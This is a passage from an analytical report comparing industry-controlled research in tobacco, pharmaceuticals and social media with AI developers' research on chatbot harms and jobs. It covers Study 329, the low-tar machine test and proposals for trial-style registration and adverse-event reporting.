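Self-selection is the main weakness of both studies. People fill in such a form because they already believe a chatbot did harm, so the answers can't show how common harm is or what caused it, as Morrin and colleagues say. Both teams recruited through the Human Line Project, so some people may appear in both studies, and agreement between the studies is weaker evidence than it would be if the samples were separate.

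Morrin and one of his co-authors declare that OpenAI funds their other mental-health research but had no role in this study. Another co-author, Etienne Brisson, runs the Human Line Project, a support group that has an interest in showing that chatbots do harm, and declares that he is not paid for that role. Both interests are relevant, but the results do not serve OpenAI's interests, and King's College London researchers did the coding independently of the support group.

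### Proposals for reporting harm

OpenAI knows how many people use ChatGPT but usually not what happens to them afterwards. Support groups hear about some of the worst outcomes but not about the people who had similar conversations and were fine. Moore and colleagues propose that companies share anonymised records of adverse events, including borderline cases, with independent researchers and public health authorities. In medicine, an adverse event is a harm that follows a treatment, whether or not the treatment caused it. Moore and colleagues also want companies to publish the results of safety experiments, whatever they show. Morrin and colleagues call for studies that follow people over time instead of asking them to recall what happened. DT Next suggests regular transparency reports, perhaps quarterly, like those that YouTube, Meta and Reddit publish on other safety problems.

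Quarterly figures would be the easiest of these to produce and would supply the missing trend, but they would depend on the same detector, which outsiders haven't seen. Shared records would let outsiders apply their own definitions and see from the borderline cases where the company had drawn its line. If a company shared only flagged conversations, researchers still wouldn't see the cases its detector missed, so they would also need a random sample of unflagged conversations and a way for families and doctors to report harm directly. Data donation, in which users hand over their own logs, doesn't require a company's permission, but the sample would again be self-selected.

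To protect privacy, a shared record could omit the conversation but include the date, the model version, the reason for the flag and any known outcome. With these records and the number of weekly users, researchers could check whether the rate of reports fell after an update like the one in October 2025. They would have to account for publicity, since one widely read news story could double the number of reports without any change in the model.

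## Tobacco: research and measurements funded by the industry

OpenAI's critics can see only what the company chooses to release about users in distress. Cigarette makers once had the same control over what their critics could see, but lawsuits later forced them to make public tens of millions of pages of internal documents. Researchers can now compare what the companies told smokers with what company scientists and lawyers were writing at the time.

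### The Frank Statement and the research it promised

By 1953 several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer. That year the presidents of five American cigarette companies met to plan a response and hired a public relations firm, Hill & Knowlton. According to *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009), the D.C. Circuit's appeal ruling in the government's fraud case against the industry, they agreed that none of them would advertise its brand as less likely to cause "you-know-what". On 4 January 1954 the companies ran a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in more than 400 newspapers. In it they denied that anyone had proved cigarettes cause lung cancer, and called for more research. The industry held this "open question" position for more than forty years.

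The companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, to pay for the research. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* reports that John Hill, the head of the public relations firm, convinced the executives that funding science would serve them better than shunning it. Grants could support scientists who doubted the link between smoking and disease, and keep a controversy going.

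There was some basis for calling for more research in 1954. In the fraud case *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* (2006), Judge Gladys Kessler accepted that scientists reached no consensus on the link between smoking and disease until the US Surgeon General's report of 1964. She still concluded that the companies began falsely denying the link in the 1950s, because they had already acknowledged it in internal documents.

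The Council spent much of its ordinary grant money on respectable research into the biology of disease, but this research did not test whether cigarettes caused disease. The Council also ran "special projects", which the companies used to obtain favourable results and expert witnesses for their court cases. Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* describes how law firms that represented the companies funded further studies, including some on whether genes, stress or low-protein diets contribute to disease.

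If an industry pays for many studies of how stress and heredity affect lung disease and few of smoking, the published research will contain a great deal about causes other than smoking, even if each study is sound. A company's lawyer can then cite that research to tell a jury that a smoker's illness might have come from something else.

Guardino and Daynard write in *Tobacco industry lawyers as “disease vectors”* that tobacco companies often failed to do safety research on their products, or did it and kept the results from doctors and the public. Secondhand smoke was especially sensitive because executives feared that their own studies would produce unfavorable results. In 1988 the companies created the Center for Indoor Air Research to fund such studies with an appearance of independence. They also produced a "Japanese spousal study" to refute a 1981 study that linked secondhand smoke to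 lung cancer. Hong and Bero (2002) found that the companies considered several ways to hide their involvement, including paying for the study through the Center.

### Why lawyers chose the projects

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. Confidential communications between a company and its lawyers are usually exempt. Tobacco companies involved lawyers in research, hoping to protect it from discovery. The lawyers also learned about any science that might come up in court. In 1986 J. K. Wells, a lawyer at Brown & Williamson, wrote that its parent company should "cease producing information" in Canada, Germany, Brazil and elsewhere that would help people suing it.

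*Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) examined internal documents from Brown & Williamson and its parent, British American Tobacco. It concluded that scientific merit played little role in choosing outside projects, although the industry had told the public that projects went through proper scientific review. At Brown & Williamson, lawyers also controlled who could see internal scientific reports. Lawyers therefore influenced at least three of the seven control points: what to ask, who did the analysis and what to publish.

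The 1995 study relied partly on documents from an anonymous source, who may have picked the most damaging ones. But the millions of pages that came out later, mostly through court cases, support its account.

### Public statements and private knowledge

The companies also created the Tobacco Institute, a trade association that handled much of their joint publicity. These examples, all from the appeal ruling, compare the industry's public statements with what its own people had written or heard.

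| Subject | Inside the industry | In public |
|---|---|---|
| Addiction | Brown & Williamson's general counsel called nicotine "an addictive drug" in 1963 | A Tobacco Institute official said on television in 1994 that there was "no chemical addiction" |
| Pregnancy | Philip Morris's head of research had informed its president about the risks by about 1969 | The president denied any hazard in a 1971 television interview |
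| Cancer | Reynolds scientists called the presence of carcinogens in cigarettes "now well established" | 28 years later Reynolds called the link between smoking and disease "an open controversy" |
| Secondhand smoke | Consultants told the industry that the 1981 study was correct | The Tobacco Institute claimed that the study contained a statistical error |

William Farone, who worked at Philip Morris for eighteen years, testified that he never spoke to a scientist there who said smoking doesn't cause disease. Hindsight or resentment can colour a former employee's testimony, though Kessler found Farone credible. A letter from the Tobacco Institute's own head of public relations is harder to dismiss. He warned the Institute's president that their basic position might be "subject to a finding" that they were making false or misleading statements to sell cigarettes.

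The government had sued in 1999, and the trial took nine months. In August 2006 Kessler ruled that the companies had run a scheme to defraud smokers, which included suppressing research. But she found that the government had failed to prove that the companies deliberately held back less hazardous cigarettes. The appeals court upheld most of her ruling in 2009.

On appeal, the companies argued that scientists hadn't yet agreed about secondhand smoke when they made some of their statements. The D.C. Circuit answered that the question was whether the companies themselves knew the statements were false or misleading. Such knowledge distinguishes fraud from a conflict of interest. The government needed the memos to prove it, because published papers would rarely have been enough.

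### How the files became public

Whistle-blowers leaked the first large batches of documents in the mid-1990s, about forty years after the Frank Statement. In 1998 a lawsuit by Minnesota and a health insurer led to a much larger release. Later that year the big companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states, which led to the release of millions more. The agreement also required the industry to dissolve the Council for Tobacco Research, the Tobacco Institute and the Center for Indoor Air Research, as *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* notes. Kessler later ordered the companies to keep the documents from their American health lawsuits public for 15 years, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc., et al*.

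Even this huge archive is incomplete. Kessler refused the government's request that the companies publish all the health and safety information in their files, so the public mainly sees documents that someone demanded in a lawsuit. Some evidence no longer exists. In 2004 Kessler fined Philip Morris $2.75 million because eleven executives and officers had violated her order to preserve documents, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*. In 2006 she ordered the companies to publish corrective statements, but the advertisements did not run until 2017 and 2018, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*.

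Bero points out that nobody has comparable documents for most other industries. Tobacco and asbestos companies may look uniquely dishonest partly because courts opened their files. Without such documents, we can't conclude that other companies behaved better or just as badly.

### Reviews of passive smoking

Most doctors and officials rely on review articles to summarize the research on a hazard. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero published a study of 106 reviews of the health effects of passive smoking. Authors with ties to the tobacco industry had written 31 of the reviews, and 29 of those (94%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13%).

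The odds that a review with industry ties would find no harm were therefore 29 to 2, or 14.5, compared with 10 to 65, or about 0.15, for the other reviews. That is an odds ratio of about 94. After adjusting for each review's quality, topic, year and whether it had been peer reviewed, Barnes and Bero got 88.4. Authors with industry ties were about seven times as likely to find no harm (94% versus 13%), not 88 times, because an odds ratio is different from a ratio of probabilities. The margin of error for the odds ratio is wide, from 16 to 477, because only two of the industry-tied reviews found harm, but even 16 would be a very large effect.

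None of the other factors, including quality, predicted the conclusion. A reader who checked only how well a review was done would have missed the pattern. Bero makes the same point about sponsorship bias in general, noting that company-funded research doesn't consistently use worse methods.

The odds ratio can't show that money changed anyone's mind. Companies could simply have hired scientists who already doubted the danger, which would fit Hill's advice to support sceptics. Law (1993), in *Environmental Tobacco Smoke and Mortality*, reviews a 1992 book on passive smoking by the statistician P. N. Lee. Law notes that Lee had argued for many years that there was no hazard, and objects that the book didn't disclose Lee's consultancy for the tobacco industry. Lee may have believed everything he wrote, but a reader would still want to know that the industry was paying him, because it had little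 reason to hire scientists who believed the opposite.

The pattern has continued since the documents were written. Tobacco in Australia, an online reference work, cites a 2017 analysis of tobacco papers in a toxicology journal. Of the papers with industry-affiliated authors, 76% drew conclusions that favoured the industry and none drew unfavourable ones.

Bero has interests too, because the American Cancer Society and a University of California programme on tobacco-related disease funded her work. Neither would have welcomed a finding that industry money makes no difference. But anyone can look up the reviews and recount them, so her interests are much less of a problem than the secrecy around the industry's studies.

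Critics with a conflict of interest can still be right. The tobacco industry criticized the US Environmental Protection Agency's 1992 assessment of secondhand smoke, and Bero acknowledges that some of the criticisms were valid and that the agency improved the report in response. She adds that the volume of industry comments probably delayed the report.

### The machine that measured tar

Tar is the sticky residue of cigarette smoke, and for decades a brand's official tar figure came from a machine test. In the standard test, the machine draws a two-second, 35-millilitre puff once a minute until the cigarette burns down to a set length. A filter pad catches the particles. A technician weighs the pad before and after, then subtracts the water and nicotine from the weight gained to get the tar. *A method to study the effect of bronchodilators on smoke retention* describes a version of this procedure.

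In 1966 the US Public Health Service concluded that cigarettes with less tar and nicotine were probably less harmful, according to *Cigarettes Butts and the Case for an Environmental Policy*. The same year the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, allowed companies to state machine-measured tar and nicotine yields in their advertising. The idea was reasonable, but it failed because people do not smoke the way the machine does.

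Cigarette makers could lower the machine's reading by punching tiny holes in the paper around the filter, so that part of each puff was fresh air. Smokers want a certain amount of nicotine, so they take bigger or more frequent puffs, inhale more deeply, smoke more cigarettes, or cover the holes with their fingers or lips. This is called compensation, and much of it is unconscious. Drawing harder also makes the holes less effective, because the share of each puff that comes through them typically falls as the flow rises, as *Approaches for the design of reduced toxicant emission cigarettes* explains.

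Suppose a smoking machine takes ten 35-millilitre puffs from a cigarette without ventilation holes, drawing 350 millilitres of smoke. If air from holes in a "light" cigarette makes up half of each puff, the machine draws 175 millilitres of smoke and records roughly half the tar. A smoker who takes ten 55-millilitre puffs from the light cigarette and covers some of the holes, so that air makes up only a quarter of each puff, draws about 410 millilitres of smoke, more than the machine drew from the ordinary cigarette.

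A Japanese study, *Smoking cigarettes of low nicotine yield does not reduce nicotine intake*, measured smokers' nicotine intake by testing their urine for cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine. According to the figures on the packets, smokers of the weakest cigarettes should have taken in one-eleventh as much nicotine as smokers of the strongest. Their cotinine levels were more than half as high (535 against 1,010 nanograms per milligram of creatinine, a substance used to adjust for how dilute the urine is). Smokers of the weakest cigarettes did take in less nicotine, so the packet figures had some meaning. But people who choose weak cigarettes may be lighter smokers to begin with, so the difference doesn't show that switching brands would help anyone.

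According to the D.C. Circuit, tobacco companies knew by the late 1960s and early 1970s that low-tar cigarettes were unlikely to be healthier, and for some time they understood better than health officials how smokers compensate for the lower nicotine. The companies studied how to make light brands satisfy addicted smokers while still testing low, and advertised those brands to people who were worried about their health or thinking of quitting. By 2005, light and low-tar brands made up 83.5% of American cigarette sales.

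The FTC withdrew its guidance on the test in 2008, after 42 years. In Australia, health authorities had published machine readings since 1967, and the readings stayed on cigarette packets until 2006, according to *The Effects of Filter Ventilation and Expanded Tobacco*. The companies told the appeals court that the FTC had in effect approved the word "light". The judges disagreed, because the agency had allowed only statements of the numbers, not health claims. Still, the official numbers made the claims more believable. A machine that took bigger puffs would have given more accurate readings, but no fixed routine can imitate people who change how they smoke when the cigarette changes.

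### How well the comparison with AI holds

Critics of AI companies often compare them to tobacco companies. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) compares how the two industries influence academic research and cites a Reuters report that Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in AI papers.

The comparison between tobacco and AI is strongest on how funding steers research. The Council for Tobacco Research could mislead people by funding sound studies of other causes of disease, and an AI developer could mislead them by funding sound studies of time saved but none of jobs lost. The tar test is also a good warning, because companies designed cigarettes to give low tar readings on a testing machine, much as developers can tune models to a benchmark.

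However, the evidence of dishonesty is much stronger against tobacco companies than against OpenAI. A court found that tobacco companies had deceived the public for decades, after a trial with almost 14,000 exhibits. Nothing comparable exists for OpenAI's economic research, where the main allegation rests on anonymous sources. That lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because the tobacco industry's critics also had little of it before the leaks. But it would be unfair to assume that AI developers are dishonest because tobacco companies were.

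Cigarettes also do little good for the people who smoke them, so society loses little by refusing the industry's help. The *BMJ* and several other medical journals no longer publish research that tobacco companies fund. If economics journals refused research funded by AI developers, they would lose most of the evidence on what people use AI for. AI can also be useful, so a study that finds benefits may be correct.

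The most important difference is that outsiders could show that smoking kills without the industry's help. Doctors asked patients with and without lung cancer whether they smoked. Hirayama's 1981 study in Japan could detect the effect of secondhand smoke by comparing non-smoking wives whose husbands smoked with those whose husbands didn't. The companies could dispute these findings but not prevent them. Economists can likewise use payroll records to study AI and jobs, but finding out which workers used AI, and for what, is harder than asking people whether they smoke.

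Light cigarettes are a closer parallel to AI. Smokers could say which brand they bought but not how much tar they inhaled, and for years the companies understood smokers' actual intake better than the officials who recommended low-tar brands. Outside researchers could eventually find out how much smokers inhaled by testing their urine. No such test can reveal what a chatbot told someone in a crisis, so researchers have to get the conversation from the user or the company.

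## Pharmaceuticals: company trials and the rules that opened them

Courts opened the tobacco industry's files decades after the companies wrote them. Drug makers have to show their evidence much earlier, because they can't sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed it, and regulators elsewhere have similar power. The company plans and pays for most of the trials used to judge whether its drug works. This system spares taxpayers the cost and stops firms from selling first and leaving others to look for harm, but it also puts the party with the most to gain from a good result in charge of the research.

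*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) describes what drug companies must give the FDA. A company must register every trial it intends to use in an application. The trial's protocol, or written plan, must state in advance how the company will collect and analyse the data. The company then reports the results it got by those methods and submits the raw data so that FDA statisticians can redo the analysis. Doctors rely mostly on journal articles, and for a long time companies had much more freedom over those.

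### How much sponsorship changes the results

In 2017 Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues measured sponsorship bias in a review for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence. The review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, combined 75 papers that each compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with other studies. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials in total, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. In this table, a risk ratio above 1 means the outcome was more common in company-sponsored studies.

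| Outcome | Risk ratio | Margin of error | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favoured the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Conclusions favoured the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favoured the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agreed with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

If 60 of every 100 independent trials found that a drug worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 76 of every 100 company trials did. This difference is much smaller than the one Barnes and Bero found in reviews of passive smoking. The figure for harms is too uncertain to show a difference in either direction.

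Reviewers normally judge a trial with a checklist, which includes items such as whether patients were assigned to the drug at random and whether the researchers kept track of them. Lundh and colleagues found that company trials did as well as others on nearly every item, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and staff from knowing who is getting the drug. So, as with the reviews of passive smoking, checking the quality of the studies would not have revealed the pattern.

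The checklist misses decisions that companies make before and after the trial. The University of Sydney (2017), where one of the reviewers worked, lists the framing of the question, the choice of design, selective reporting and "spin" in the conclusions among the ways a sponsor can influence a study. For example, a company can run a trial without error but compare its new drug with too low a dose of a rival's. A more innocent explanation for the favourable results is that companies may drop weak drugs early, so the ones they put through large trials are more likely to work. Lundh and colleagues conclude that sponsorship "leads to" favourable results, which is a little strong for a comparison that can't rule this out.

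More recent figures show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 trials with industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of those funded only by companies and in 80% of those with mixed funding. Both figures are probably higher than they would be for ordinary trials, because doctors tend to cite successes.

### Antidepressant trials that doctors never saw

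Publication bias is hard to measure because researchers can't count studies they don't know about. The FDA's files solve this problem because they include failed trials. Turner and colleagues used them to list 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and then searched the journals for each one. The FDA had judged 24 of the trials negative, 12 questionable and 38 positive, meaning that the drug beat a placebo (a dummy pill) on the main outcome in the protocol.

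| FDA's judgment | Trials | Article agreed with the FDA | Article presented the trial as positive, against the FDA's view | No article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

Of the 51 trials reported in articles, 48 (94%) appeared successful, but in the FDA's files, 38 of 74 (51%) were successful. The 11 articles that contradicted the FDA all highlighted a positive result as if it were the main outcome. Nine of them left out the planned main outcome, on which the drug had shown no significant benefit.

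Turner and colleagues also compared the drugs' effect size in the FDA's data and in the journals. Effect size is the difference between the average results on the drug and on placebo, divided by the standard deviation of patients' scores. It was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, about a third higher. On a depression scale with a standard deviation of 8 points, those figures correspond to advantages over placebo of about 2.5 and 3.3 points. The drugs did work better than placebo on average, but by less than doctors had reason to believe from the journals.

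Missing trials account for only part of the inflation. The FDA's figures for just the trials that reached a journal give an effect size of 0.37. So roughly 0.06 of the increase came from leaving trials out, and the other 0.04 came from how the articles reported the published ones.

Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had withheld the missing trials or journals had rejected them. But they could count the missing trials, whereas outsiders can't count any economic studies OpenAI hasn't published.

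The problem isn't confined to antidepressants. *Reporting bias in medical research* found examples of selective reporting in 40 medical conditions.

### Study 329

In 1994 SmithKline Beecham, which later became part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), began testing its antidepressant paroxetine, sold as Paxil, on teenagers. Study 329 randomly assigned 275 adolescents with major depression to eight weeks of paroxetine, imipramine (an older antidepressant), or placebo. *Efficacy of paroxetine in the treatment of adolescent major depression* (Keller et al., 2001) concluded that paroxetine was "generally well tolerated and effective".

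Fourteen years later, Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015), in *Restoring Study 329*, reanalysed the data and concluded that the drug was neither effective nor safe for these patients. They did so under an initiative that invites outsiders to publish a corrected account of a trial if its sponsor won't.

The two teams largely agreed on the effectiveness numbers. On the Hamilton scale, a standard measure of depression, scores fell by an average of 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo. The protocol had defined a difference of 4 points as large enough to matter to patients, and the difference of 1.6 was not statistically significant. None of the other planned outcomes showed a significant benefit either.

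The 2001 paper reported statistically significant benefits on four outcomes that were not in the protocol. For example, the protocol counted patients as responding if their Hamilton score halved or fell to 8 or below. By that definition, 67% responded on paroxetine and 55% on placebo, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper also reported the share of patients whose score fell to 8 or below, whether or not it had halved, and that difference was significant.

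The company's internal report tested 28 outcomes. If the drug did nothing and the outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one would look significant at the usual 5% level would be 1 − 0.95²⁸, or about 76%. The real chance was lower because measures of depression overlap, but the risk of a false positive is why a trial has to name its main outcomes in advance. The report stated that the company had chosen the four extra outcomes about two months before anyone learned which patients had received which drug. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for the plan setting out those outcomes but never got it.

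The raw data made a larger difference to the findings on harm. The company had coded suicidal thoughts and acts mostly as "emotional lability", a term that could also describe mood swings. Le Noury and colleagues recoded the clinicians' descriptions without knowing which drug each patient had taken. They also included the weeks in which patients were coming off the drugs.

| Patients with suicidal or self-injurious behaviour | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Imipramine (95) | Placebo (87) |
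|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 paper | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Company's internal report | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 2015 reanalysis | 11 | 4 | 2 |

The new count makes the pattern harder to attribute to chance. If paroxetine made no difference, at least five of the paper's six cases in the paroxetine and placebo groups would fall in the paroxetine group about 12% of the time. At least 11 of the reanalysis's 13 cases would fall there only about 1% of the time.

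The 2001 paper also grouped adverse events in a way that hid harm. It combined psychiatric problems with headaches and dizziness under "nervous system", which gave 115 events on paroxetine and 65 on placebo. Headaches and dizziness made up 54 of the events on paroxetine and 50 of those on placebo. Without them the totals are 61 and 15, so the ratio rises from less than two to about four.

Le Noury and colleagues, who reanalysed Study 329, had interests of their own. They disclose that one of them had testified as an expert for people suing GSK over paroxetine, and that a law firm had paid another to analyse company documents in a case about the study. These interests hardly affect the result on effectiveness, because the team's figures match the company's. The counts of suicidal behaviour depend more on judgment, and the team acknowledges that coding a few patients differently would change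 them. It posted its data so that others could try different codings.

GSK defended the 2001 paper as accurately reflecting the "honestly-held views" of its investigators. According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, a writer at a medical communications company wrote all the drafts, with limited input from the named authors, and the company sent the study to doctors who were prescribing paroxetine to teenagers. Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025) reports that the authors have denied that the paper was ghostwritten.

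In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle civil and criminal charges, including some over its promotion of Paxil for adolescents. The journal that published the Paxil trial known as Study 329 didn't attach a warning to the paper until September 2025, after a lawyer had sued the journal's owner and publisher. By then other papers had cited the trial 451 times. Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil 'Study 329'* (2026) reports that a judge dismissed the suit in March 2026 because the lawyer had no standing, and that the journal was still reviewing the paper.

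### Registration, posted results and raw data

Since Study 329, regulators and journals have made it harder to hide a trial or change its outcomes. The US government opened ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register of trials, in 2000, but companies were slow to use it. In 2004 a group of leading medical journals announced they would publish only trials that researchers had registered in advance. Registrations rose by 73% over five months in 2005.

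A 2007 law made registration compulsory for many trials and required sponsors to post summary results, whether or not a journal accepted the paper. Sponsors must now register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and post results within 12 months of collecting the data on the main outcome, as *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* explains.

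Public registration lets any reader compare a trial's planned outcomes with its reported ones, which only the FDA could do before. Posted results give readers the numbers from trials that no journal published. But neither would have revealed what "emotional lability" meant in Study 329. Le Noury and colleagues needed individual patients' records to find that out.

GSK provided about 77,000 pages of those records, but only through a remote desktop so slow that effectively only one person could do the work. The team got through the records of 93 of the 275 patients and found at least 1,000 pages missing. A company can therefore grant access to its data and still make them very hard to check. Outsiders get less access to the data from many other trials. Of the 409 highly cited trials from 2019 to 2022, the study classed only five as having data available to others.

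Outsiders can do more when they have a company's complete results. GSK had to post the results of all the trials it sponsored, and *The Efficacy of Paroxetine and Placebo in Treating Anxiety and Depression* (Sugarman, Loree and colleagues, 2014) used them to assess paroxetine across every relevant trial, published or not. Patient-level data can also expose problems in research that companies didn't control. *Restoring STAR\*D* (Xu, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed part of an influential US government-funded antidepressant study and reports that the study's major publications departed from the planned analysis.

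There is some evidence that the rules have helped. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the earlier comparison for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals accurately reported 7 (47%) of the 15 trials that the FDA had not judged positive, compared with 11% for the older drugs. The inflation in effect size fell from 0.10 to 0.05.

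That study's list of trials provides even better evidence for registration. Of the 30 trials, 22 had a number in a public register, and all 22 were published in a journal, although one article merged two failed trials into a single positive analysis. Six of the eight unregistered trials were never published in a journal. Registration may not explain the whole difference, because the unregistered trials may also have differed in other ways, and five of the six unpublished ones tested the same drug. Lawsuits and bad publicity probably also made companies more careful.

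Many sponsors still break the rules. In 2026 the FDA reported that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law still had no results on ClinicalTrials.gov after the deadline. On 30 March it wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. The FDA's commissioner accused companies of suppressing bad results, but the letters also covered publicly funded trials, and some researchers may simply have neglected the paperwork. A government audit in 2022 found that the National Institutes of Health, which funds much of American medical research, had not made sure its own trials complied.

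*Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies* gives the maximum fine as $14,724 per study per day, which comes to about $5.4 million for a trial one year late. But Turner and colleagues noted in 2022 that the government had left more than $5 billion in potential fines uncollected. In the 2026 letters, the government asked only for voluntary compliance.

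### Which of these rules would work for AI

A drug trial tests a fixed product, measures an outcome chosen in advance, and compares patients who took the drug with similar patients who didn't. In a study of chatbot logs, however, the company may replace the model partway through, the logs cover thousands of kinds of request with no obvious main outcome, and they exclude people who don't use the product. Readers would learn little from posted results unless the company had first said what it was trying to find out.

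Advance registration would help with that, and would work best for experiments in which a developer gives a feature to a random half of its users, because these are effectively trials. Suppose a developer has more business customers waiting for a new AI agent than it can serve, and gives them access in random order over a year. It could then test whether customers who get the agent early advertise fewer junior jobs than those still waiting. A register entry could settle all seven control points before any results exist.

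| Control point | What the developer would commit to |
|---|---|
| Whom to sample | All business customers on the waiting list on 1 January, including those that use the API |
| What to ask | Whether customers with early access advertise fewer junior jobs |
| How to classify answers | A written definition of "junior", the exact model version that applies it, and its error rate on adverts that people have labelled |
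| Which measure to report | Junior job adverts per customer over 12 months, with all other measures marked as exploratory |
| Who analyses | Named staff and an outside economist, with a list of everyone who can ask for changes |
| What to publish | The main result within a year of the last data, whatever it shows |
| Who can check | An outside body that holds the data and the code |

The developer could still change its plans, but readers would see what changed and when. Anthropic, for example, changed its classifier between two editions of the Economic Index. It would have had to announce that change before it knew whether the automation figure would rise or fall.

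Studies of ordinary chat logs are harder to register, because the data already exist and an analyst can look at them before writing the plan. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* notes that American law doesn't require registration of observational studies, the medical equivalent. A developer could avoid this problem by registering a study before the data exist, for example in December for logs it will collect from January to March. It could also let its analysts explore a tenth of the accounts freely, and then register one question to test on the rest. OpenAI could still publish a surprising pattern in its logs, as long as it labelled the finding as unplanned.

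Developers may object that registering a study would reveal a product to competitors before its release. The register could seal entries for a year and publish only their number and dates, so that outsiders could at least count the studies that developers never published.

It would be harder to make AI developers take part. Medical journals could insist on registration because drug companies wanted the prestige of publishing in them, but OpenAI and Anthropic can put their reports on their own websites. A journal has some power over AI research, but only over papers submitted to it. Retraction Watch's *CEO of AI company loses paper on cognitive impact of generative AI* (2026) describes a psychology journal that retracted a survey paper because its author, the head of a small AI company, refused to show the editors her data.

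A duty to publish could also discourage research. A drug maker has to run trials to show that its drug works before it can sell it, but an AI developer can release a model without studying its effect on jobs. If the developer had to publish every result, its lawyers might advise against starting such studies. A register would therefore work best if governments or large customers also required certain studies, as the FDA does. If registration stays voluntary, readers could still give more weight to registered studies, which would give developers that expect good results a reason to register.

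## Social media: research that depended on the platforms' consent

For years no law required Facebook to share its data with outside researchers, whereas drug makers have to show regulators their trials. The company, which renamed itself Meta in 2021 and also owns Instagram, decided who could study its users, with what data and for how long. The EU's Digital Services Act has since given some researchers a legal right to request data. Facebook is still the closest precedent for AI developers, because in both industries companies hold most of the evidence and can change their products during a study.

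### Social Science One

In April 2018 Facebook agreed to supply data to outside researchers through Social Science One, a new organisation led by the political scientist Gary King and the law professor Nathaniel Persily. Facebook was facing criticism at the time because Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of its users through an academic's app. Facebook would have no right to approve what the researchers published. The researchers did not receive the full dataset until early 2020, partly because of disputes over how to protect users' privacy. Facebook eventually protected it by adding random noise to aggregated data.

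The dataset covered 38 million web links that people had shared publicly more than 100 times between January 2017 and July 2019, according to infoDOCKET's *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset Now Available For Academic Research*. Researchers used it to study how false and misleading stories spread. But it left out about half of Facebook's US users, because it included only those who had engaged with political pages enough to reveal their leanings, according to the Social Science Research Council's *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021).

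Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino in Italy, found the error in 2021. He noticed that the researchers' data didn't match the figures in Facebook's first "Widely Viewed Content Report", a newly published list of the most-seen posts and links, Engadget reports. By then researchers had been using the data for about two years, and Social Science One had shared them with at least 110 people, according to Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*. King said some of the errors might matter little but others could be serious. Persily, who had stepped down as co-chairman, called the episode "a fundamental breach of promises" and an argument for regulation.

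Suppose unreliable sites supply 10% of the links that politically engaged users see and 2% of the links that everyone else sees. If the two groups are the same size and see equally many links, the true share is 6%, but data that omitted everyone else would give 10%. Such an error would make Facebook look worse, so there is little reason to doubt the company's explanation that it was a technical mistake.

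The researchers had chosen their own questions and could publish what they liked, but they still got a wrong sample because Facebook alone controlled who was in it. Giglietto could catch the mistake only because the company had released a second set of figures for a different purpose.

### What Instagram's surveys could show

Days after that error came to light, The Wall Street Journal began publishing stories based on internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, had copied before she left. The best known concerned Instagram and teenagers. One slide from 2019 read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls".

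The surveys behind such slides asked teenagers which problems they had recently had, such as loneliness or feeling bad about their bodies, and whether Instagram made each one better, made it worse or had no effect. Facebook replied that the "one in three" referred only to girls who already had body image issues. If 400 out of 1,000 girls had such issues, a third of them would be about 130 girls, or 13% of the total. Facebook also said that for 11 of the 12 problems, all except body image, more of the affected girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt.

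Facebook was right about the denominator, which its own slide had got wrong. But the surveys couldn't establish whether Instagram helped or harmed the girls, because each girl had to guess how she would have felt without the app. She may blame it for unhappiness that began at school, or fail to notice its effect on her. This weakens the claim that Instagram harmed a third of these girls and, equally, Facebook's defence, since the 11 favourable results came from the same kind of question.

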